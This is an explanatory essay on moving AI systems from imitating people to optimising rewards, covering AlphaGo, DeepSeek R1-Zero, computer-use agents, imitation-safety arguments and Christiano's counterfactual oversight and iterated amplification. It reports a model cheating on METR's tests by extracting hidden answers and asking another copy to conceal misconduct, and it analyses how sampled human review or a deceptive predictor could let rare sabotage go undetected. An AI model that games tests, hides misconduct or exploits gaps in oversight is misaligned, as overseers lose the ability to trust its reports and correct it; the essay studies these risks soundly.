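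## When the system stops copying and starts optimising

An exact copy of a help-desk employee would be only as good as she is. Developers already train programming agents on whether their programs pass tests, as well as on records of human work. This training rewards good results even if no person would have reached them that way, so a system can become better than the people whose records it started from. But copying has a safety advantage, because a good copy does roughly what a person would do and a system that learns from results may not.

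### When a copy beats its teacher

A system trained only to copy a person sometimes outperforms that person, even without a reward signal. Bratko reports that researchers had occasionally seen this in every area where they had cloned control skills by the late 1990s, and that they called it the *clean-up effect*.

A likely explanation is that people have lapses and the copy averages them out. Suppose an employee needs eight steps to handle a request, takes the right action 95% of the time at each step, and otherwise slips at random. She completes 66% of requests without a slip ($0.95^8$). Behavioural cloning teaches the system to give the right action a 95% probability at each step. The system never slips if it always takes its most probable action, but it slips as often as she does if it picks actions at random in proportion to their probabilities, as language models often do when they write.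 The early flight clones always gave the same action for the same state, which fits how smoothly they flew.

Pooling several people's records can have a similar effect. If five employees each choose correctly between two options 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 84% of the time. But if most of them have misunderstood the refund rules and each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. Taking the majority reduces rare, random slips but makes common mistakes more consistent.

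Averaging can remove good judgment as well as slips. If an employee phones one customer in twenty because something in the message worried her, averaging may treat those calls as slips. Sekhari and colleagues showed that recordings alone may not be enough to tell the difference. A copy that picks the most common action will also never find a better procedure that nobody used. The gain from averaging out slips is therefore modest, and the early clones that showed it were still brittle when the task changed.

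### Is human level a ceiling?

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that a language model trained on human text can become more capable than the people who wrote it, though others disagree. His argument is about models like OpenAI's GPT series and has four steps.

1. Training scores the model on the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, across a huge collection of text.
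2. Predicting a text can take more ability than writing it.
3. So greater ability keeps improving the score even after the model has matched the people who wrote the text.
4. The task is different from being a person, and harder, so a model that became good at it would probably not think as people do.

Step 1 describes how developers first train these models, and nobody disputes it. For step 2, Yudkowsky gives the example of a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. Someone can write "3233 = 53 × 61" by picking the two primes and multiplying them, but a model that has read only as far as "3233 =" has to find the factors to predict the rest. When the primes have hundreds of digits, a computer can still multiply them instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product. In a more ordinary example, researchers write down the result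 of an experiment they ran, while a model reading their paper has to predict that result from the text before it.

Predicting someone's mistakes can be harder than making them. An employee can mistype an order number without effort, but predicting which digit she will get wrong would require knowing a great deal about her. Yudkowsky compares a system that predicts such mistakes to an actress who plays someone's mistakes without being equally prone to them.

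Step 3 follows if it is only a claim about what training encourages. In the comments, Yudkowsky said he was answering the claim that imitating human text can't produce abilities that people lack. His examples refute that claim, but they don't show that any real model will get far past human level. Several commenters replied that models of a realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of text, may never predict that well, and that no language model is going to factor enormous numbers. Much of a model's useful skill may also come from reproducing the steps people write down when they work through a problem. Copying those steps stops adding skill at about human level, even though the training score could still improve.

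Step 4 is the weakest. Commenters pointed out that human brains also predict their next sensory input, and that doing this perfectly would be as hard as predicting text perfectly. Yudkowsky agreed that the human task is not easier in that sense and said he had not meant to claim it was. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a related point using predictive coding, the neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensation. If that theory is right, learning by prediction does not by itself make a mind unlike ours.

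Even a model with more than human ability would not automatically do better work. Asked to continue an employee's record, it would predict what she would write, including her mistakes. An employer who wants better answers than hers has to train the system to do something other than predict the most likely continuation. One reviewer of Yudkowsky's post called the debate academic by 2024 because developers were already training models on much more than the prediction of human text.

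### From human games to none

The board game Go offers a clear comparison between learning from people and learning from results. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. According to DeepMind's paper in *Nature* that year, one of AlphaGo's neural networks first learned by behavioural cloning. It trained on about 30 million positions to predict the moves of strong human players, and got 57% of them right. The network then played against earlier versions of itself and learned from whether it won or lost. The improved version won more than 80% of its games against the version that had only learned to copy people.

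During a match, AlphaGo also searched ahead through possible moves. The search worked better with suggestions from the network that copied human moves than from the stronger network. DeepMind thought this was because people consider a varied set of good moves, while the stronger network had concentrated on a single best one.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, used no human games. It began by playing at random, knowing only the rules. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability $p(a)$ for each move $a$ and an estimate $v$ of who will win. Before each move, a search tries 1,600 continuations and produces an improved set of probabilities, $\pi(a)$. When the game ends, $z$ is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training reduces

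$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a) \ln p(a)$$

for each position, plus a small term that keeps the network's parameters from growing too large. The part with the logarithm is the behavioural cloning penalty, but the demonstrator is now the system's own search. Because the search looks ahead, its moves are usually better than the network's first guesses. The network learns to copy them, which makes the next search better still.

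After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so this result does not show how much learning from human games had limited the older version. DeepMind made two fairer comparisons. It trained the same kind of network on human moves, and this network predicted human play better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day of training. DeepMind also compared a larger AlphaGo Zero with AlphaGo Master, which used nearly the same method but started from human games. The larger AlphaGo Zero won 89 games out of 100.

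Go is unusually well suited to optimisation because a computer can simulate it perfectly and the rules determine who won. A help desk has neither advantage, because simulated customers only approximate real ones and there is no agreed score for a tactful reply.

### Reasoning without worked solutions

A program can check many of the answers in mathematics and programming, which places these fields between Go and customer service. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a model it had trained to solve such problems without giving it any worked solutions. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer, and received a reward if the answer was correct and in the right format. Its success rate on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to more than 70%. During training it began to write longer solutions and go back over its own steps, although this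 stage of training included no demonstrations of either.

R1-Zero depended more on people than AlphaGo Zero did. It began as a language model already trained on a vast amount of human writing, including mathematics. It was not given examples of how to use what it had learned to reason through a problem.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often switched languages partway through, because the reward depended on the answer and not on whether a person could follow the steps. To make its main model, R1, DeepSeek therefore put some examples back. It began training with a few thousand readable worked answers, partly edited by people, and added a reward for staying in one language. It reported that this reward slightly reduced performance, though R1 still scored nearly 80% on AIME after further training. The human examples helped make the reasoning readable, but little of the problem-solving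 skill depended on them.

### Computer use and robots

According to *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026), many systems that operate a computer through its screen learn first by behavioural cloning, from human demonstrations or scripted examples, and then by reinforcement learning. Cloning teaches short actions well but not the recovery from errors that long tasks require. Morales and Sammut applied the same combination to flight long before language models, in *Learning to Fly by Combining Reinforcement Learning with Behavioural Cloning* (2004).

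The difficulty in optimising is getting a score for each attempt. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used AI programs to write both the tasks and the code that scores them. For each task, one program prepared the computer's starting state and a correctly finished state, and another wrote the scoring code. The second program saw the task and both states but not the first program's scripts, so that the score would measure whether the agent had done the task, not whether it had followed the first program's steps. The process repeated until the scoring code could tell the two states apart. This produced 32,112 tasks in 110 applications, most of them imitation websites.

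The two models first learned to copy 3,578 successful recordings of another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, instead of recordings of humans. They then went through reinforcement learning on about 11,000 tasks. Over both stages, the smaller model rose from 54.5% to 62.1% on a test of desktop tasks, and the larger from 62.2% to 72.6%. A training curve puts the smaller model at about 53% after the copying stage, slightly below where it started, so its whole gain came from reinforcement learning. Neither model clearly outscored Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got 72.9%.

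Reinforcement learning also taught the model to group actions. After the copying stage, the model took about one action each time it looked at the screen. After reinforcement learning, it averaged between 1.4 and 1.9, and tasks took 33% to 45% fewer steps. It grouped predictable actions, such as opening a menu and choosing "export", but not actions whose results it needed to see before continuing. Wang and colleagues attribute the grouping to a limit on the number of steps, which favoured attempts that finished sooner.

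Where nobody can write a check for each task, another model can judge the result. Sumyk and Kosovan had a model look at the final screenshot and decide whether the agent had succeeded. It made mistakes in both directions, so they measured how often and adjusted the reward. If $\tilde r$ is the verdict (1 for success, 0 for failure), $e_-$ the chance that the judge passes a failure and $e_+$ the chance that it fails a success, the corrected reward is

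$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - e_-}{1 - e_+ - e_-}.$$

If 20% of real failures pass ($e_- = 0.2$) and 10% of real successes fail ($e_+ = 0.1$), an attempt that passes gets 1.14 and one that fails gets −0.29. Over many attempts, real failures average 0 and real successes average 1. The table shows the agent's success rates when it trained separately for each operating system.

| Test | Before | Judge's verdict as reward | Corrected reward |
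|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld (Linux) | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

The correction helps when errors are spread evenly across attempts, but not when the agent finds a kind of final screen that the judge always wrongly accepts, because every such attempt would still earn the full 1.14. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that the judge's error rates may change as the agent improves and starts reaching different screens.

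Robots are making the same change more slowly, because each attempt takes real time. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described a model, π*0.6, that learns from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and corrections made when a person took over. A second model estimates how close the robot is to completing the task at each moment, and training uses these estimates to tell which actions helped. The company reported that this more than doubled the rate of work on some of its hardest tasks, and that a robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. People still supplied the demonstrations and corrections.

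### Why a copy should be safe

A careful employee makes mistakes of a familiar size. She may refund the wrong customer or lose her temper, but she won't break into the courier's database to find out where a parcel is. If a system does only what she would do, each of its decisions should risk about as much harm as one of hers, although thousands of copies could make the same mistake on one day.

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this reasoning to the fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Training pushes an imitator towards behaviour indistinguishable from a person's. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with such control would let humanity die out. A system that did either would therefore be imitating people very badly, and a highly advanced imitator is likely to imitate them well.

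Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, most of which propose that something inside the imitator could take control of it. One, which they attribute to Yudkowsky, is that a system able to predict people's planning must contain a planner, which might pursue aims of its own. They reply that the system would use the planner's output only to make a prediction. A system that predicts how a thief would plan a robbery has no reason to carry the plan out. They add that the planner's choices would so far have had effects only inside the computer, so the simplest model it could learn of its own actions would not include the outside world.

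Another objection, which they attribute to Krueger, is that "achieve the goal in the best possible way" is a simpler description than "achieve it as a person would", so training might settle on it. An employee's records of reducing complaints could then teach a system to reduce them by any means available. They answer that the system has to fit all the records, in which people's plans are visibly imperfect and nobody seizes every available resource just to be certain of success.

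The hardest objection, from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, is that a system might copy people during training only to avoid correction, then act differently once in use. Cohen and Hutter reply that the part of the network that determines whether to copy would have to output "yes" every time during training. A constant output is not useful, so further training would probably replace that part. They concede that their argument depends on how developers design the network and is not a decisive refutation.

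The reasoning is convincing about deliberate catastrophe, but it assumes the copy is accurate. Misleading cues and compounding errors can make a copy behave in ways no person would, as when a car ignores a pedestrian because a dashboard light is off. Such a failure can kill someone, but a failing copy is much more likely to blunder than to carry out a long and competent plan against people. Iterated amplification, in which a system imitates a person who has copies of the system to help her, is meant to go beyond human level while keeping this protection against deliberate catastrophe.

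### What changes when results earn a reward

The argument assumes that training pushes the system towards behaving like a person. Once developers reward results, training instead pushes it towards a high score, by whatever means the score allows. Cohen and Hutter make this distinction themselves. They think reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term could threaten humanity's survival, because developers train them "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible".

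A help desk might give its system a point whenever a customer does not write again within a week. The system earns the point if it solves the customer's problem, but also if its reply is so confusing that the customer gives up. A system trained on the score might send such a reply, while one that copied an employee who wanted to do her job well would not, because she would not send it herself.

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its estimate of the model's *time horizon* depended almost entirely on how it scored the model's attempts to cheat. A model's time horizon is the length of software task that it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counts a model as cheating if it raises its score by exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions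 that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from it than from any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up.

| Cheating attempts scored as | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
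| Successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method put GPT-5.6 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the resulting range is so wide.

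This doesn't prove that reward training caused the cheating. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat, and people cheat on tests too, so a model could have learned some of it from human text. But training a model on a test that counts these attempts as successes would teach it to cheat more. A careful contractor asked to write the software would have known that reading the hidden answer defeated the purpose.

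*CUA-GYM* used one program to prepare each task and another to write its score, partly to close the gaps. Wang and colleagues say that their precautions reduce cheating without ruling it out. Their score also checks only the computer's final state, so it can't distinguish an agent that edits one line of a document from one that deletes the document and recreates it with the line changed. On a real computer, the deletion might also destroy the file's history.

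In a gradual handover, the measurement problem may matter more than the cheating. If a manager gives the system more work each time its score passes a threshold, a system that had learned to raise its score dishonestly would get the most work. Coverage would rise smoothly, along with reported quality.

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly. OpenAI monitored its own use of the model, told METR about incidents and avoided training against the model's written reasoning, which could have taught it to hide its intentions. In one incident, however, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR said it may become more worried if later models show less misbehaviour, because they could have learned to avoid detection, and a test before release can't settle whether they have. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report before publication,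 but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

### Whether human data still holds the system back

Developers rarely let the score decide everything. They usually start from a model trained on human text and subtract a penalty when its behaviour moves away from that model. The trained policy $\pi$ then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] - \beta \,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{copy}}), \quad \text{where} \quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{copy}}) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{copy}}(a)}.$$

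The KL divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from the copy, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that is penalised. If the copy gives an action a probability of one in a million and the new policy always takes it, the divergence is $\ln(1{,}000{,}000)$, or about 14. An action that gains one extra point is then not worthwhile at $\beta = 0.1$, where the penalty is 1.4, but becomes worthwhile at $\beta = 0.01$, where the penalty is 0.14. *CUA-GYM* included a penalty of this kind in training, and the model still developed its new habit of grouping actions. That habit was harmless, but it shows that the penalty slows change without preventing it.

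Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the penalty for departing from the copy could fail even if developers set it strictly, because the copy is only a guess about what people would do. Suppose an employee would never send a refund to her own bank account, but the copy gives this a probability of one in a million because the records cannot completely rule it out. A policy identical to the copy incurs no penalty, yet by the same measure it is infinitely far from the employee's behaviour. This does no harm here, because the policy would still send such a refund only rarely. In an unfamiliar situation, though, the copy has to give more probability to actions that people would not take, and a system that seeks reward can exploit this.

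Their main proof concerns an ideal copy that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the human records and favours short ones. Any program that explains the records well can be extended with the instruction "if a certain event ever happens, do whatever earns the most reward from then on". Until the event happens, the old and new programs predict exactly the same actions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. If the added instruction takes 40 bits of code, the copy gives the new program at least $2^{-40}$ times the weight of the old one. A policy that waits for the event and then maximises reward therefore incurs a total penalty of at most about 40 bits, however long it continues, because the new program predicts everything it does afterwards. By comparison, a system that drifts from the copy by only 0.01 bits per word accumulates a penalty of 100 bits in 10,000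 words.

More human data barely helps, because it rules out events that have already happened, but simple events that have never happened remain available for an extremely long time. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

The proof applies to an ideal predictor and a system clever enough to find the best strategy, and no current model is either. Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model, Mixtral, with a penalty of this kind. It learned to exploit simple behaviours that the copy had not ruled out. They call the result bad but not catastrophic, and say today's systems are too weak to show the predicted failure precisely. Their experiment does not show whether the strategies that earn the most reward are simple, as the proof requires.

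The evidence that human data still has a strong influence comes mostly from how today's models behave. The host of *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* was surprised by how capable Anthropic's Claude Code had become while staying friendly and accepting correction. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts that this is some evidence about current models. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that training on human text is safer than reinforcement learning, and that future systems will differ from today's in ways that make this friendliness a poor guide to their behaviour. A commenter on his later essay, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), gave the optimists' reply that a system built on human imitation may keep human-like goals even as rewards make it much more capable.

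DeepSeek's R1-Zero began mixing languages, which shows that training on rewards can wear away a human habit that isn't itself rewarded. A few thousand examples and one extra reward restored much of the habit, which suggests that developers can put such habits back if they notice the loss. But a tendency to read hidden answers is much harder to notice than unreadable language, especially in a model that has learned to conceal it. Friendly behaviour in ordinary use is also weak evidence of what a model will do when it can gain by cheating, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on some tests.

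Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The penalty would be based on the cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* instead of an ordinary copy. This imitator caps each action's probability at the lowest value given by any of its leading candidates for the person's policy. If even one leading candidate would never refund its own account, the imitator gives that refund a probability of zero, and any policy that might issue it receives an infinite penalty. Nobody yet has an efficient way to build this imitator, so Cohen and colleagues could not test the proposal. Even if it worked, people would have to stay available to step in when the imitator defers to them in situations that the records do not cover.

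## Letting a prediction of human judgment stand in for the human

A system that does all of a help desk's work may still need people to judge that work. An employee might approve each large refund before the money goes out, or read a sample of finished conversations. Their judgments also leave a record, which pairs each proposed action with a yes or a no, and a system can learn to predict these verdicts. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later worked at OpenAI, proposed letting a system act on such predictions and checking only a tiny share of them with a person.

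### A coin toss before each decision

In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano starts from three familiar arrangements. A fully autonomous system acts without supervision. With a human *in* the loop, the system does what a person tells it to. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can override it, as a safety driver does. He adds a human in the *counterfactual* loop, where the system does what it predicts a person would have told it to do if it had asked. Each time the system needs a judgment, it goes through these steps:

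1. It tosses a coin that almost always comes up tails. In Christiano's example the chance of heads is 0.001%, or one in 100,000.
2. On heads, it sends the case to a person with the relevant context. Her answer can arrive long after the decision.
3. Whichever way the coin lands, it predicts what she would say if it consulted her, and acts on that prediction.
4. When she does answer, her verdict becomes a training example for the predictor.

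If a customer asks for a £400 refund, the system predicts whether the supervisor would approve it and pays or refuses within seconds. For one request in 100,000, she also receives the file and can spend an afternoon on it. The system therefore learns to predict her considered view, which may be better than the one she would form in the half-minute a live approval allows. One person can oversee many machines this way. Christiano notes that because no request has to wait for the reviewer's answer, a committee could fill the role, or in the extreme case a whole electorate.

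This approach depends on accurate predictions. In 2018, Evans and colleagues tried to predict the judgments people reach after long thought, with poor results, although today's language models start with far more knowledge. Christiano argues that if the predictor understands people very well, any failure comes from either a wrong prediction or a mistake that the real supervisor would also have made. A weak predictor would let through errors that the supervisor would have caught. To decide when to trust the system, Christiano suggests recording the circumstances of some decisions, having people think about them at length, and comparing their conclusions with the system's predictions and with the snap decisions people made at the time. If the system's predictions are closer to the considered conclusions than the snap decisions are, the case for asking a person on the spot is much weaker.

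### Why the coin ignores how sure the system is

If a system refers only low-confidence cases to the supervisor, the supervisor never sees its confident mistakes, such as the one about the parcel that is 40 days late. Choosing cases at random gives each one the same chance of review, so confident mistakes appear in the sample about as often as in the work as a whole.

In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano adds that the toss must come after the system has decided, and the system must be unable to predict it. The reviewed cases then can't differ noticeably from the others, so a system that does well on them must be doing well in general. If the shop reviewed only Monday's refunds, a system could learn to be careful only on Mondays. Random review also keeps up with change, because a new product appears in the sample as soon as customers start asking about it.

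Christiano regards all this as a strict version of ordinary good practice, in which a developer keeps labelling a small random sample of live cases and training on them. He expects that a less demanding method would usually be enough, and would be surprised if anyone ever needed a cryptographically secure coin. A help desk can also combine the two methods, deferring doubtful-looking cases to a person and sampling the rest.

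### Why the chance never reaches zero

One of Christiano's two reasons to keep consulting people is to keep them sharp, since a supervisor who steps in once a century may have forgotten what she is supposed to do. He considers this a very weak requirement because it applies to each person, not each machine. Someone responsible for a warehouse of thousands of machines could stay in practice by reviewing a few decisions a day. This assumes that a few a day is enough to preserve a skill, which is a separate question.

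The other reason is training data. A sophisticated system may need few direct observations. If it hears the supervisor say "Please be careful with those boxes", it can predict that she would object to a plan that involves dropping them. A weaker system may have to consult her regularly, though many copies of the system can share her answers. In both cases the human's share of the judging can become extremely small but does not disappear.

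### What ten reviews a day can miss

Suppose the shop grows until its system makes a million decisions a day. At 0.001%, the supervisor reviews about ten of them. Now suppose the system makes a particular serious error, such as sending one customer's address to another, once in 100,000 decisions. That is also ten times a day. Let $N$ be the number of decisions a day, $e$ the error rate and $p$ the chance of review. The average wait before a reviewer sees the error is

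$$\frac{1}{N e p} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00001 \times 0.00001} = 10{,}000 \text{ days},$$

or about 27 years. By then the system has made the error about 100,000 times. That total is $1/p$ whatever the error rate is, so a rarer error takes longer to come to light but happens just as often before it does. Christiano himself points this out in Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors*. If people review 1% of decisions at random, a single mistake that the system hears about stands for 99 that it doesn't.

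| Chance of review | Reviews a day | Average wait to see the error | Times it has happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | 27 years | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 days | 1,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 10 days | 100 |

At five minutes each, 10,000 reviews take about 830 hours, or a day's work for more than 100 people. If the supervisor reviews ten a day and finds nothing wrong in a year, she has seen 3,650 good decisions. That shows, with 95% confidence, only that the overall error rate is below about 0.08%, which still allows around 820 errors a day.

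How much this matters depends on how much harm an error does. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano argues that if each decision matters little and the system keeps retraining on new cases, its average performance is what counts. It may do badly for a while when circumstances change, but the total harm done while it adapts stays small. This reasoning applies to sending ten customers a day the wrong lamp but not to leaking ten addresses a day, and for a payment system or a power grid even one error could be too many.

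### Finding rare errors sooner

Christiano considers slow learning the strongest reason to give each decision a substantial chance of review. He also suggests focusing review on the cases most likely to be surprising. Suppose a simple filter flags the 1% of decisions that involve a customer's personal details, and half of the address errors are among them. If the supervisor spends five of her ten daily reviews on random flagged cases, she will see an address error after about 13 months instead of 27 years. Her sample no longer represents all the decisions, so she has to give the flagged cases less weight when she estimates the overall error rate. The filter also helps only with the kinds of problems that somebody thought to look for.

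People can also look for rare errors before the system serves customers. *Learning with catastrophes*, a post from 2016, treats this as a game between the system and an adversary, a second program that invents situations. On the help desk, the adversary might write messages from fake customers trying to get a stranger's address. A judge marks any outcome that would be a catastrophe, which Christiano defines as something we are unwilling to let happen even once. Each catastrophe becomes a training example with a penalty, and the game restarts. The system handles real customers only after the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row.

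Christiano saw serious problems with adversarial training and did not think it could work alone. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he founded, lists some of them. Users may try things the adversary never considered, or search for weaknesses with more computing power than it had. An intelligent system might also behave well whenever it suspects that it is in training. ARC is therefore trying to estimate how often a network would fail by analysing the computation it has learned, without needing to observe a failure. The methods for doing this do not yet exist for large models.

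The human judge can also tell that the help desk has leaked an address, but a very capable system might do something harmful that looks innocent to her. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), an interview about an experiment with a classifier that filters a model's outputs, Ziegler credits Christiano with splitting AI alignment into the problem of actions that are hard for people to evaluate and the problem of failures that are too serious to allow even once. More reviews would help with rare failures, but not with actions that the reviewer can't evaluate.

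### Small differences that add up

Even a predictor that is nearly always right can lead a system astray. When Yudkowsky (2015) discussed the idea with Christiano, he accepted most of the argument but insisted that the predictions have to be accurate, not just reasonable given the data. He imagines ten barrels that a person can look into and the system can't. The first nine hold red balls, so the system predicts that the person will say "red" for the tenth, which holds white ones. The guess is sensible given the data, but to the person it is an obvious mistake.

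He was more worried about small, systematic differences. Suppose that on about one refund in 100, the supervisor would stop to ask whether there had been too many refunds from a certain warehouse. For any single refund, the best guess is that she will approve it, so if a system always acts on its best guess, the question never comes up. If she reviewed the refunds herself, there would be a 63% chance of her asking it at least once in the first 100. Relying on the predictions removes that safeguard, even though each one is defensible.

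Yudkowsky expected Christiano to answer that a real supervisor who had approved 99 suspicious refunds would very likely object to the next one, so a good predictor should predict the objection. Yudkowsky replied that a system with partial knowledge of the supervisor might well miss this, and that there may be no decisive last round, only a slow decline over a million simulated rounds. The supervisor in this example also remembers her earlier decisions, whereas one consulted once in 100,000 cases has not seen the previous 99,999 and may react differently.

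Random review is better at detecting this problem than at detecting rare disasters. If the predictor always approves and the supervisor objects to 1% of cases, ten reviews a day will produce about one objection every ten days, or about 36 a year. But someone has to notice that in every disagreement the predictor approved and the supervisor objected, and not treat each one as an acceptable slip.

### Iterated amplification

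A prediction of a supervisor's judgment can be no better than the judgment itself, and some work is too large for one person to judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a proposed transit system. A city can copy a planner's judgment, which may be poor, or wait ten years to see how the system turns out. In the paper's alternative, *iterated amplification*, a person works with copies of the model being trained as assistants. The person splits the question into parts, such as what the design would cost and which neighbourhoods it would serve badly, has the copies answer them, and combines the answers.

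In their notation, $H$ is the person, $X$ is the system, and $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ is the person working with several copies of it. Training repeats one step:

$$X_{\text{new}} \leftarrow \text{a model trained to answer as } \text{Amplify}^H(X_{\text{old}}) \text{ would.}$$

At first $X$ answers at random, so the person effectively works alone, and $X$ learns to copy her answers to small questions. She can then answer slightly larger questions by splitting them into small ones for $X$, and $X$ learns to answer the larger ones directly. Each round adds a layer. If she asks ten sub-questions at a time, then after five layers the system approximates an organisation with 100,000 people at its lowest level.

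Having a person manage every one of these questions would take far too much of her time, so Christiano and colleagues put a prediction in her place. Four processes run at once:

1. The person answers sample questions with help from $X$, and a program records each sub-question she asks and how she combines the answers.
2. A second model, $H'$, learns from these records to predict her choices.
3. $H'$ takes her role and answers many more questions with help from $X$.
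4. $X$ learns to produce the final answers in one go.

$H'$ only has to learn how the human divides questions and combines the answers, which should take much less data than learning to solve the whole task.

### Five puzzles with a program in place of the person

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial problems, with a hand-written program in place of the person. One problem was to find where an item ends up when the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated up to 64 times. The program can look up the result of one shuffle. To find the result of 32, it queries $X$ for the item's position after 16, then for where an item in that position would be after 16 more. The other problems were to find the value of a variable defined by a chain of assignments, add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, and identify the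 tree that a point belongs to.

The system learned all five, at worst somewhat more slowly than one trained on the correct answers, and needed about twice as much computation per question. But it required far less supervision. Ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification consulted the hand-written program between 6,000 times (for the assignments) and 24,000 times (for the network distances).

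The method could have failed because each layer relies on the one below, so errors could accumulate. If $X$ were right 99% of the time about one shuffle, and each doubling needed two correct answers, five doublings would reduce its accuracy to 72%. The researchers found that $X$ was always a little less accurate than the combination it was copying, and that each layer was a little less accurate than the layer below, but the errors did not grow out of control. The network probably learned the general rule from examples that were mostly right, much as early flight clones smoothed out their pilots' slips.

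These puzzles can be split up in a known way. Christiano and colleagues write that their experiments don't show whether people can divide real tasks, or whether a model could learn to divide them as people do. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) confirms that the training signal had not yet come from real people, because using them would have introduced complications.

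### The dispute over the learning step

In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published Yudkowsky's long critique of the approach, with Christiano's replies inserted. Yudkowsky was excited by one of the approach's ideas, that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as safe as that person. But he objected that the learning step never produces an exact imitation, and he saw no reason to assume that the differences would be harmless.

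He illustrates this with a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. Anyone can check that it solves them, but checking that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send mobile-phone signals, is much harder. A copy that people can't tell apart from a person has passed only the easier check, and might still differ in any way that people can't detect. He also argues, as he later did about language models, that exact imitation can take more ability than doing the job. A learner able to copy a person almost perfectly would therefore already be very powerful, and might have its own aims that it could hide in the copy.

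Testing the copy against real people is limited by the same arithmetic as the leaked addresses. Yudkowsky imagines the copies exchanging a quadrillion messages, a billion of which offer an opportunity for sabotage. At each opportunity, a dishonest predictor gives an altered message a probability of one in a million, so about 1,000 altered messages get through. But it gives every honest message 99.9999% of the proper probability, so each comparison with a real person provides almost no evidence against it. A million comparisons, each requiring someone to think for a day, would shift the odds against it by a factor of only 2.7. Yudkowsky estimates that reaching odds of 1,000 to one would take seven million comparisons. Christiano guessed that a better method could expose each bad predictor with a small, fixed number of samples, but he did not have such a method.

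Yudkowsky also doubted the amplification itself. He argued that if many people each handle one fragment for one day, the organisation might carry out a plan that none of them understands, and their good intentions would have no influence on it. He asked how workers who know only arithmetic and can learn algebra in a day could arrive at Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced technique for training neural networks, while still understanding enough to steer its use. Christiano thought that people could divide up much harder thinking than Yudkowsky supposed, and proposed experiments to settle the question.

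On the learning step, Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said his approach did not depend on it. He thinks particular pressures in training make a system dangerous, and small inaccuracies alone do not. He wants to start with weak systems that aren't pursuing anything harmful, combine them in a way that keeps this true, and repeat. The copies may "mess up all over the place", as long as the errors make them less competent, not harmful.

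To make sure of that, Christiano relies on inspection. In every round the person and her assistants are more capable than the new copy, so they can examine its inner workings for harmful side effects and search for situations where it would behave badly. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the amplified team examines the model whenever it changes during training. Christiano called both kinds of inspection hard problems, and said that if either proved impossible he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

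He therefore concedes much of the objection in his reply. Imitation no longer guarantees safety, so the guarantee has to come from inspection methods that he did not have in 2018. Results on the five puzzles can't show which position is right, because a small network that learns to follow shuffles has no opportunity to hide anything.

### What developers have tried since

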